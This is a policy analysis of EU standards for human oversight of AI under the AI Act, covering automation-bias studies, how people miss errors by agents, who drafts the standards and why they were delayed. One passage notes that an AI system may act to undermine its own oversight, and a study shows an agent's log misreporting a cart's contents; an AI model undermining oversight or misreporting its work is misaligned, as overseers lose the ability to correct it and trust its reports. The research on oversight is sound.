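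*Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the trade magazine HRD, describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations. This gives some support to awareness measures, but the test concerns social prejudice, not reliance on machines, and psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behavior.

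This evidence has limits. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. The physicians in Pakistan were experts doing roughly their own kind of work, so their result can't be dismissed for that reason, but their patients were fictitious and half of the advice given to the flawed group was wrong, a far higher rate than a hospital would tolerate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers have mostly studied artificial checking tasks and are only beginning to look at how people oversee AI in real workplaces.

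### AI agents and the missing output

All of these experiments gave a person one recommendation at a time. Nannini and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC DIS 42105, the draft international guidance on human oversight, assumes a similar arrangement, in which a system with clear boundaries presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. The lender's software fits this well, since each application produces one decision that an overseer can hold back, read and change.

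An AI agent may not fit the assumption that a system has a clear boundary and produces output a person can review before it takes effect. For example, an agent might screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and email rejections. By the time a recruiter reviews the final shortlist, the rejections have already gone out. The system's boundary also becomes unclear if the agent hands the scheduling to another company's agent, which reads the candidates' calendars and writes to them itself. Nannini and colleagues think the assumption fails most clearly where one agent coordinates several others. They find a similar gap in ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, because people affected by a subordinate agent may not appear in the assessment of the main one.

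The assumption still holds for an agent that drafts an email and waits for approval. Nannini and colleagues would extend this arrangement to irreversible actions if the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. The agent would ask before sending the rejections, while continuing with steps that don't depend on the answer, such as booking rooms. The recruiter would again have a separate output to review, but the workload problem would also return, and a recruiter who approves rejections one by one may never notice that nearly all of them went to women over 50.

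*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, so people must supervise agents while they work. Testing agents beforehand can't replace this supervision, since agents are meant to be flexible and nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take. Thorough tests of such sequences also cost more than most deployers can afford.

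People can also miss an agent's errors while watching it work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a Microsoft tool that operates a web browser for its user. In their first study, 12 employees of a technology company could read the tool's steps and watch the browser live. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza with side dishes believed a log entry that three items were in the cart when there were two.

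The researchers then designed a new screen that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tried it with another 12 people. They reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants found errors faster (−0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old screen were (0.85). The study had too few participants to rule out some improvement in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is worrying because a provider could point to this screen as a well-designed oversight measure.

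Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks didn't reveal. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. In earlier interviews, people said they checked less after an agent had done well several times, so people may oversee a more reliable agent less closely.

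Requiring providers to add alerts can help overseers a great deal, because people respond well to an alarm and might otherwise miss the error. But if people intervene only after an alert, their oversight offers no protection against errors that trigger none. A system may also act in ways that undermine its own oversight, which is one reason Nannini and colleagues want some limits enforced outside the model rather than written into its instructions.

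### Whether a minimum requirement is worth having

Defenders of standards can reply that a minimum requirement helps even if it doesn't guarantee that overseers catch everything, and that having no concrete standards is worse. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* supports the second point. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always explain afterwards why its own was the best available.

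On the first point, the experiments support the reply for some requirements more than others. A warning next to a doubtful output, an easy way to correct it and a visible sign of failure all seem to help, and an inspector can check that a product has them. The case for training is weaker, since trained physicians still lost a lot of accuracy when the advice was wrong. The case is weakest for relying on people to prevent discrimination by giving them information and the right to override, because the Joint Research Centre tried almost exactly that and it did not work.

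A minimum requirement could also do harm, though the reply assumes it does not. A better screen made some people more confident in wrong answers. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal scholar's warning that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone blamed for failures they had no real chance of preventing. Green's complaint about legitimacy also applies more strongly to a cited standard than to a voluntary guide, because a cited standard carries a presumption of conformity.

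Defenders of oversight standards are right about a standard that requires measures backed by evidence, but their case is much less convincing for one that mostly requires documents. Drafters could narrow the gap between the two without setting a pass mark. They could require each provider to test its system with human reviewers and publish how many planted errors the reviewers caught and how many correct outputs they rejected. A lender comparing two products could then learn before hiring anyone that, for example, trained reviewers using one of them missed four in ten errors.

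## Who drafts the standards and who has influence

Who writes the oversight standard partly determines whether it makes providers publish how many errors their test reviewers missed. A company that sells hiring software has a commercial reason to keep that number private. A lender that buys AI and the union whose members oversee it would both like to see the number. In principle, all of them can take part in JTC 21, but it is hard to find out how many do because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts.

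### Two counts with opposite majorities

The most detailed public count of people involved in JTC 21 comes from Corporate Europe Observatory. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. They added people whom others had described as involved, and a few more from conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people they identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The other 29 belonged to none of these groups.

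The European Commission cites a questionnaire about experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represent, which JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched on 14 March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, which the public can't access.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
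|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025 |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other public pages | Experts' own answers |
| People covered | 143 | The Commission gives no number |
| Companies and consultancies | 78 (55%) | No separate figure |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 (16%) | Part of the stated majority |
| Civil society | 13 (9%) | Part of the stated majority |
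| Everyone else | 29 (20%) | Public authorities and "independents", also part of the majority |

The two results could describe the same people. A self-employed consultant who advises a software firm might well answer "independent" in a questionnaire, but Corporate Europe Observatory would list that person under consultancies. If just seven of its 24 consultants were counted as independent instead, business would drop from 78 people to 71 and lose its majority, provided that the 29 others also count as outside business. If all 24 were counted as independent, the business share would be 38%.

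Uneven response rates could have the same effect. A committee might have 110 business members and 90 others. If 40% of the business members and 70% of the others answered a questionnaire about inclusiveness, the replies would come from 44 business members and 63 others, and business would appear to be in a clear minority. The Commission doesn't say how many experts replied, so outsiders can't rule this out.

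The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, adds to the doubt. In it, the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. Some new members may have joined in the nine weeks before the questionnaire went out, but different categories or response rates more likely explain most of the change.

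Corporate Europe Observatory's count is also incomplete. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the researchers missed at least 57. The business share of 200 experts would be 39% if none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 68% if all of them did. The researchers saw no reason to suspect a bias in who advertises membership online, but consultants seem more likely to do so than civil servants, who gain nothing from it, because mentioning a seat on JTC 21 can win them clients.

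The size of the committee depends on who is counted. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*, ANEC, which represents consumers, says that there are over 100 participants and that fewer people attend the working groups than the plenary meetings. Figures of 300 and more than 1,000 experts also circulate. The largest figures probably include the national committees that comment on drafts. The British and Dutch committees alone list 141 members, so the total across Europe could easily be over 1,000.

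Neither count shows who sits in working group 4, which drafts the human oversight standard, or separates companies that provide AI from those that deploy it. That distinction matters a great deal for oversight because a provider may want to leave more risk for its customers' staff to handle, while a deployer's staff would have to handle it. Corporate Europe Observatory found more European than American company representatives, from sectors as varied as telecoms and medical devices, and their interests in the oversight standard could easily conflict.

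Counting people also misses coordination between them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions, which looked like consensus. They all had the same line manager, but either count would treat them as seven separate experts.

### Time and money

Members pay a fee to their national standards body, which is small for a large company. The work that follows is expensive for everyone, and experts typically cover their own travel and hotels. An officer in one national AI committee said that about twenty people there keep track of the work in practice, and that at most five write standards. An organisation that can spare one person to write full time may therefore achieve more than one that sends five people to plenary meetings.

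Interviews with the experts support this. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a French doctoral thesis, Gornet (2025) reports that experts from large companies tend to work in teams because their employers can afford it. Academics and people from civil society are often frustrated because they can't find the time and money. *Generative AI and international standardization* adds that full-time standards experts can advance their employer's agenda more easily because they know how to use the procedures. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

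*A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024), an earlier paper from the same interview project, found that experts agreed that the system is complex and hard to understand, and that too few people are available to work on AI standards. Many criticised how the system works but also suggested improvements. The shortage of experts gives influence to anyone who turns up regularly with a draft, whether they work for a multinational or a consumer group.

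The EU tries to reduce the imbalance by paying four organisations to take part. The table shows their average annual grants, which cover all their standards work, from machinery to AI.

| Organisation | Interest represented | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads working group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
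| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |

ETUC represents many of the people who will have to oversee AI at work, and it gets the smallest grant. If one expert costs €120,000 a year including travel, the grant pays for about three people to cover every subject workers might want a say in. Its representative Natalia Giorgi said that attending the meetings and gathering the feedback was a full-time job.

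The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system found that EU funding mostly offsets the four organisations' costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be right, because a grant can cover the cost of the meetings an organisation attends and still be too small for it to attend the others. The Commission also accepts in its evaluation that long procedures, their cost and a lack of skills still hold the organisations back.

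StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project, also pays individual experts who need support, and the Commission has funded the recruitment of outside experts from universities, small firms and civil society. SBS and ETUC started the inclusiveness task group in January 2023. Its newsletter had just over 70 direct recipients in May 2024, according to ETUC, and CEN-CENELEC later put the figure at about 500. The newsletter lets more people follow the work, but readers still have to join a national body or a partner organisation to help write standards.

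### Fundamental rights expertise

Most of the experts are also engineers, a problem that money can't fully solve. Gornet found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confuses these specialists, who are also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. She argues that standards bodies keep their texts general to be safe. As a result, the "AI trustworthiness framework", the series that includes the oversight draft, could largely repeat the law and existing ethical principles.

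That warning predates the release of prEN 18229-3 for comment in August 2026. The draft's headings on overload and on testing for automation bias suggest that it does more than copy Article 14. But Gornet's explanation still matters for the clauses under those headings, because a group that is unsure how much risk to people's rights is acceptable can avoid the question by telling providers to "consider" overload without saying what they must do about it.

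The Commission points out that groups with relevant knowledge take part, including Equinet (the network of European equality bodies) and 5Rights (which works on children's rights online). In 2026, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reached an agreement with CEN and CENELEC. Only national members vote on European standards, so the agency can contribute expertise but can't vote against a draft that ignores it.

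Some critics doubt that better expertise would be enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed civil society groups and people involved in the standards. It concluded that neither the Act nor the standards are likely to answer the hard legal and political questions raised by the Act's requirements. For example, a human rights lawyer in working group 4 could explain what courts have said about wrongly refused benefits, but would have no special authority to choose how many wrong refusals an overseer may miss.

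### Votes and posts

The four EU-funded organisations can argue in working groups but can't vote on the finished text. Gornet's thesis says at one point that the EU gave such organisations voting rights, but ANEC, one of the four, says it has none, which matches CEN-CENELEC's rules. Only the national bodies vote, so it matters who sits on their AI committees.

Three of these committees publish enough information for a rough comparison, again by Corporate Europe Observatory:

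- **France.** Industry makes up more than half of AFNOR's committee. Academics and researchers account for 18% and civil society for 4%.
- **Britain.** Industry also has more than half of the seats at BSI. About one in five members is an academic, and two of the 89 come from civil society.
- **The Netherlands.** Thirty of the 52 listed members come from industry. Branches of Philips outnumber civil society organisations.

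Suppose the draft oversight standard says that a provider "should" test how many alarms one person can handle, and a nurses' union wants it to say "shall". Through ETUC, the union can send an expert to working group 4 to argue for the change. The group works by consensus, so a persistent and well-prepared expert has a real chance. If the group refuses, the union has to persuade national committees one at a time, and in France and Britain it would find very few natural allies. A medical software company with offices in both countries could oppose the change in both committees and again in the working group.

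People who hold posts can have more influence than their single voice suggests. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, not their employer's. But one JTC 21 expert explained that a delegate can still abstain in a way that makes others object, or support a text without enthusiasm.

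Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that the meeting after Dublin was at a university in Bath. Hosting a meeting is weak evidence of influence over a text, and who holds the posts matters more.

The working group convenor, who judges whether there is consensus, may hold the most important post in the drafting. SBS, the small-business organisation, has no vote but leads working group 2, so the evidence on convenors doesn't all point to large companies having the most influence. The group handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Under SBS's leadership it produced EN 18286, the first AI standard with legal effect.

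The EU has tried to limit foreign influence by changing who may decide. It left ETSI, the European telecommunications body, out of its request for AI standards. ETSI lets companies join and vote directly, and the Commission had complained in 2022 that multinationals held more votes there than the bodies representing everyone else. That year the EU also adopted a rule on who decides on the standards it requests. The rule limits the power of non-EU bodies such as BSI but does little about non-EU companies. An American firm with a branch in Dublin can still work through the Irish national body, whose vote counts in full.

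### One text that participants changed

The best-documented dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said American technology companies pushed hard to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The companies started with an advantage because a Microsoft employee had edited the text in SC 42 and was also the editor of the corresponding project in JTC 21.

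Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with organisations, while the Act deals with products. The committee finally agreed to go through the standard's text line by line, keep what fitted and depart from it elsewhere. The Commission had also judged the international standard unsuitable, and the work led to EN 18286. A large company held the editor's post in both committees but did not get the result that this expert says its side wanted.

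It is unclear who deserves the credit, because the drafts and comments that could settle this are confidential. The experts' objections may have been decisive, or the Commission's refusal may have made any other outcome pointless. People from civil society told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. They may well be right, but outsiders can't trace a particular clause to any of them.

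International texts also shape the European ones in a less visible way. In autumn 2024, JTC 21's progress chart showed that more than a third of its planned standards were highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. Seven of those ISO/IEC standards had a listed editor, and six of the editors worked for companies. When a European group starts from such a text, supporters of the existing wording have an advantage because critics have to argue for each change.

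### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory began by asking the Commission, in May 2025, for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of working group 2. It complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July, before it had an answer. On 28 August, the Commission replied that the department responsible did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for.

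The Commission had explained in January that CEN-CENELEC uploads the minutes to its platform after each meeting, and several Commission officials have access to the JTC 21 folders there. The Commission's position that it doesn't hold the minutes makes sense only if having access to a file on another organisation's platform doesn't count as holding it. The platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, so although the Commission monitors the drafting closely, it can't tell from the official list who employs the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to review its refusal but, according to the Commission, did not.

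Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains 13 questions and a request to inspect documents, including a list of the members and their affiliations. The Commission had said that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produce them. She found this hard to reconcile with the EU court's view that the Commission must monitor the work in detail.

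The Commission replied more carefully on 12 February 2026. It said the quotation was incomplete, accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts, and maintained that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies. This was a modest but useful result of the complaint, because the Commission can't easily disclaim responsibility for the process again.

However, the Commission refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. It argued that those groups help it prepare laws and policies, while standards committees do a different job in private organisations that set their own procedures. It also argued that conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies that build AI. It said only that before the names of members or their documents could be published, somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model, which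 relies on selling standards.

The argument about conflicts of interest is sound, but it addresses only part of the complaint. Publishing that an expert works for Microsoft, or that a consultant has Microsoft as a client, would let readers of a draft judge whether seven similar comments came from seven organisations or one, without excluding anyone from the committee. The business model isn't a convincing reason to keep affiliations secret either, since publishing them is unlikely to reduce sales. It is a better reason to keep drafts confidential, because a free draft might replace some sales of the finished text.

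In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, was satisfied with the Commission's answers on how it monitors the work and what it does to include more groups. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open, and asked for a meeting by mid-June. She also noted that the EU court had ruled only on access to finished, approved standards, not on whether the public may see minutes or lists of participants.

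In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but made suggestions on transparency. According to the decision's summary, she took into account that the Commission is working to involve more of civil society in the process. Her announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), opened with the request for more transparency rather than the finding in the Commission's favour.

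The Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind the Commission, which also can't simply rewrite the rules of private associations. But the Commission has an unusually good opportunity to act on the suggestions, because it has proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Legislators could use the new regulation to require standards bodies to publish experts' employers and clients, at least where a standard will support a law on fundamental rights.

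For now, the Commission advises anyone who wants to see the documents to join a national body and ask to take part. Gornet observes that standards bodies understand transparency as openness among their members, not towards the public. Joining a committee is impractical for a journalist or a rejected job applicant who wants to read its minutes.

### SC 42, IEEE and NIST

Even less is public about who participates in SC 42, the international committee. People who work in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 is more diverse and that large technology companies almost completely dominate SC 42. The best available numbers come from a 2004 study of ISO as a whole, which found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants, researchers less than a tenth and non-governmental organisations 3%.

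American and Chinese influence in SC 42 is hard to separate. The American national body runs the secretariat, but in January 2025 the chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm. Employees of Huawei, the Japanese company Fujitsu and the American company Nvidia led working groups, as did a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. Grouping these posts by employer therefore gives a different result from grouping them by country. Neither grouping proves that a government directed the work, since an expert at a multinational may care more about its products than about the policy of the country where the company is based.

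Company rivalry has shaped international standards before. Gornet recounts how Microsoft promoted its office document format as an ISO/IEC standard in 2008, although ISO and IEC already had a standard for such documents that IBM supported. The proposal failed at first, then passed with 75% of the votes of participating members of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. Critics alleged that supporters had packed national committees and bought votes. The episode shows that one vote per country gives limited protection against a company that can influence many national committees at once.

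The European organisations for consumers, workers and the environment have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC work. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said they would have to double their resources to attend at both the European and international levels. Some people can take part in both with fewer resources through a national committee. Luxembourg's national AI committee, for example, gives its members access to both JTC 21 and SC 42, according to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). But this helps only people whose national body runs such a committee and who have time to read two sets of drafts.

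This makes the international guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, harder for unions and consumer groups to influence than the European draft. A weak clause in the international guidance could become the starting text for a later European revision, though it would not by itself bind anyone in Europe. Companies outside Europe may use only the international guidance.

IEEE has no national committees, and an engineer needs only a membership or a one-off payment to vote in a ballot of individuals. An academic in a country with a weak standards body may find this much easier than working through a national committee. But a firm that lets ten engineers spend working hours on an IEEE project can have ten participants.

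NIST does most of its consultation in public. It received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations on drafts of its *AI Risk Management Framework*. It also published comments, so readers can compare what a company asked for with what changed in the next draft, which they can't do with JTC 21. But NIST answers to the US government, and in July 2025 the White House called on it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. It is harder to find out who wrote a European standard, but no single government can order such a change to its text.

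## Why the standards are late and what the delay has done

The European Commission asked for a standard on human oversight in May 2023. The public could first comment on a draft in August 2026, 39 months later. By then CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, and the EU had postponed the rules that the standard supports.

Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's research service and the catalogues of standards bodies. DIN's catalogue entry *Information technology* records when SC 42 began work on ISO/IEC 42105, the international guidance on human oversight.

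| Date | Event | Months since the request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards by April 2025 | 0 | European Parliament |
| 21 August 2023 | SC 42 begins ISO/IEC 42105 | 3 | DIN |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the AI Act | 14 | European Parliament |
| April 2025 | First deadline passes | 23 | European Parliament |
| June 2025 | Commission replaces the request and sets a deadline of August 2025 | 25 | European Parliament |
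| August 2025 | Second deadline passes | 27 | European Parliament |
| October 2025 | First public enquiry opens, on the draft of EN 18286 | 29 | iTeh Standards |
| 24 November 2025 | Ballot opens on the draft of ISO/IEC 42105 | 30 | ETUC |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286 | 38 | CEN-CENELEC |
| 7 August 2026 | German enquiry opens on the oversight draft, prEN 18229-3 | 39 | DIN |
| 7 October 2026 | German enquiry closes | 41 | DIN |
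| 14 October 2026 | Commission cites EN 18286 | 41 | Digital Policy Alert |

No result of the oversight enquiry was public in early December 2026. The enquiry may have continued after the German closing date, because national consultations can close before the overall deadline, as ETUC points out in its newsletter.

JTC 21's own forecasts have been unreliable. In April 2025, ETUC told readers to expect delays, with drafts going out for consultation one after another over the summer. The first went out at the end of October. At a meeting in Copenhagen that November, the committee presented a new calendar, with the enquiry on oversight due to open on 23 January 2026. It opened 28 weeks late. In between, JTC 21 split up a joint draft on logging, transparency and oversight, and by July ILNAS listed three separate drafts.

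### Slow drafting or unrealistic deadlines

The second deadline was impossible to meet. The Commission adopted its new request on 23 June 2025 and wanted the standards by 31 August, 69 days later. No draft had yet reached public enquiry, and that stage alone took 84 days for EN 18286. The committee's secretariat seems to have had a different date in mind, since its slides for national governments, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), put the deadline at August 2026.

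The first deadline gave the experts more time, almost two years. They spent more than half of it writing for a law that could still change, because the Commission made its request 14 months before the EU published the Act.

The early start on the AI standards seems to have gained little, judging by the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements, such as routers and browsers. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI accepted the request for that law's standards in April 2025, and the first one came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That took 19 months, half as long as the first AI standard. But the AI Act dates from June 2024 and the Cyber Resilience Act from October 2024, so each law's first standard came out about 25 months after the law itself. Two cases are weak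 evidence, and the first standard to be ready is probably one of the easier ones.

ISO/IEC 42105, which also covers human oversight, is a second comparison. It needs no approval from the Commission, yet SC 42 took 27 months from the start of the project to a ballot on the draft. JTC 21, the European committee, took 26 months from the date of the AI Act to the enquiry on its oversight draft. It was very late by the Commission's calendar but about as fast as SC 42.

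### Five explanations for the delay

**Changes to the law.** The Commission's instructions for the final version of the Act arrived in June 2025, two months after the first deadline. ETUC had reported in late 2024 that the Commission was drafting them. The experts could keep working because they could read the Act itself from July 2024, but their official task remained the 2023 one for almost a year after that.

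JTC 21 also chose to write more of the text itself. In September 2024, ETUC reported that the committee had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Joint work might have been faster, but the Commission later judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act, and a joint text could have failed for similar reasons.

**Consensus and inexperience.** The secretariat's slides say that the standards are highly complex and the first of their kind, that agreement takes time, and that many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards. At the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise, which is consistent with the secretariat's account. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for that meeting, but a large committee with few experienced drafters can easily produce comments faster than it can deal with them.

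In late 2025 the working group was finishing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on the risk management draft. At 15 minutes each, 400 requests would take 100 hours, or about 17 full days of meetings. Outsiders can't tell whether the requests came from careful reading or from the stalling that some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected.

One reason for the delay is that methods for measuring AI systems are immature. The one finished standard, EN 18286, covers a provider's internal procedures, which an auditor can check without measuring how well an AI system performs. The drafts that need measurements were further behind. At the end of 2025, JTC 21 was still preparing working drafts on bias and datasets and asking for more contributions on datasets.

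Even established industries struggle to write standards that pass assessment. In slides covering all fields, CEN-CENELEC (2026) lists the main reasons standards failed between January 2024 and November 2025. Among them were tests that were not reproducible or did not demonstrate compliance objectively, and an annex that did not properly match clauses to the law. A test of whether an overseer notices a wrong credit decision is harder to reproduce than a test of whether a toy burns, so the oversight draft was always likely to be among the slow ones. EN 18286 also had the advantage that its drafters could borrow from ISO/IEC 42001.

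**The standards depend on each other.** The draft of EN 18286 that iTeh Standards reproduces refers readers to an annex of the risk management standard for the scope of fundamental rights, but that standard was then only a working draft. Oversight depends even more on other standards. A provider can't choose oversight measures before it has identified the risks, and overseers can't review past decisions unless the system has logged them. JTC 21 has a group that looks for conflicts and gaps between its drafts, including terms that working groups use differently.

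Work on a standard can continue, though more slowly, while the standards it depends on are unfinished. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 before the risk management standard was finished. Splitting up the joint draft may also help, since a dispute about oversight no longer holds up the logging requirements.

The Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, only two months before the first deadline, and found faults in their detail, structure, scope and fit with one another. It did not publish examples. For oversight, a clause requiring that people "can intervene in time" would be too general to test, while a two-second limit would suit a robot but make no sense for a loan decision.

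Some of these problems lasted. In December 2025 the working group was still clarifying which organisations the risk management draft applied to. The cybersecurity draft needed a complete rewrite after the Commission reviewed it again. The likeliest reasons the drafts weren't ready are that the subject is hard and the final instructions came late. Slow voting doesn't explain most of the delay, because the experts didn't have good texts finished early and waiting for a vote.

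### Publishing first and answering comments later

By late 2025 the Commission was calling the standards "long-overdue", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had already agreed on emergency measures at a meeting on 14–16 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the new procedure:

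1. A small group of experts who are already active finishes six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The working groups receive each draft for information and final comments.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry as usual.
4. If the countries approve it at enquiry, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and publish it.
5. JTC 21 deals with the comments from the enquiry in the next edition, which it starts to prepare straight after publication.

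The boards wanted the standards by the end of 2026. They called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. The oversight draft was late enough to qualify, but the announcement doesn't name the six drafts, so it is unclear whether it is one of them.

EN 18286 took the ordinary route. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and its formal vote closed 20 weeks later, on 11 June. The committee used that time to revise the text and hold the vote, so the shortcut could save up to about four and a half months per standard.

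The drawback of the short route is that the public comments on a text that nobody will change before it takes effect. Suppose a nurses' union points out during the enquiry that a clause lets a provider send one overseer far more alarms than anyone can handle. On the ordinary route, the working group considers the comment and can correct the clause before the vote. On the short route, CEN and CENELEC publish the clause as it stands. The Commission can then cite the standard, and providers that follow it get a presumption of conformity until a new edition is drafted, approved and cited. A national body that shares the union's concern can vote against the whole draft, but it may hesitate to delay the standard by months over one clause.

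The Commission plans to check each draft before the enquiry, which is a partial safeguard. Its officials are well placed to spot a requirement that doesn't match the Act, but they are less likely than a nurse to know how many alarms are too many, and the nurse's comment arrives after their assessment.

To finish the risk management standard sooner, the working group had already set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks, planning to return to them in 2026. JTC 21 also began an overview of the coming standards, partly to help organisations prepare while the standards were late. It expected the enquiry on the overview in early 2026, and the overview was still in development in July.

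### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed tying their start to the availability of standards and other support. The European Union's amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, instead sets fixed dates:

| Type of system | Original date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
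| Sensitive uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

According to the Official Journal, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. (The Parliament's research service gives a conflicting adoption date of 29 May.) The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old rules would have started. A provider of hiring software therefore didn't know for certain until late July whether it had to comply in August.

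The regulation twice cites the late standards as a reason for the postponement. It also cites delays in issuing guidance and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act. The postponement might therefore have been needed even if the standards had been finished on time, because some countries would have had nobody to enforce the rules.

Fixed dates are better than the Commission's proposal. If the rules had waited for the standards, any company that wanted to delay the rules would have had a reason to slow the drafting. Article 14 will now apply to credit software on 2 December 2027, even if the Commission has not cited an oversight standard by then.

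The postponement also widens an exemption. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt the whole model. A company that sells its first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The lender that buys it would probably be exempt from Article 26 too, so neither company would have a duty under the Act to ensure that someone can catch a wrong refusal.

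With the original date, this exemption would have covered only credit systems sold before August 2026. It now also covers those sold in the following 16 months. Software changes often, and a major redesign ends the exemption, so many systems will lose it within a few years. Until then, providers have a reason to avoid improvements that an authority might call significant, which could include a better screen for overseers. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without a major redesign.

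The regulation also makes more work for the standards bodies. It requires the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product safety law. These are supposed to build on the AI standards the Commission has already cited, but it has cited only one so far.

### Faster routes

For general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the EU uses a code of practice, published in July 2025, a year after the Act. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, and it presents the code as a practical tool comparable to standards, according to the European Parliament. Providers can rely on a code that has passed an official assessment, but its legal effect is weaker than that of standards because it gives them no presumption of conformity.

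Some of the code's text needed explaining after publication. Commitment 8 covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks of the most capable models. It divides the task into four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, 15 months after the code, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this commitment. The report finds that the division of responsibilities most needs clarification, and it supplies a detailed checklist. Drafting the code quickly had left part of the work for later, and the shortcut for standards would do much the same.

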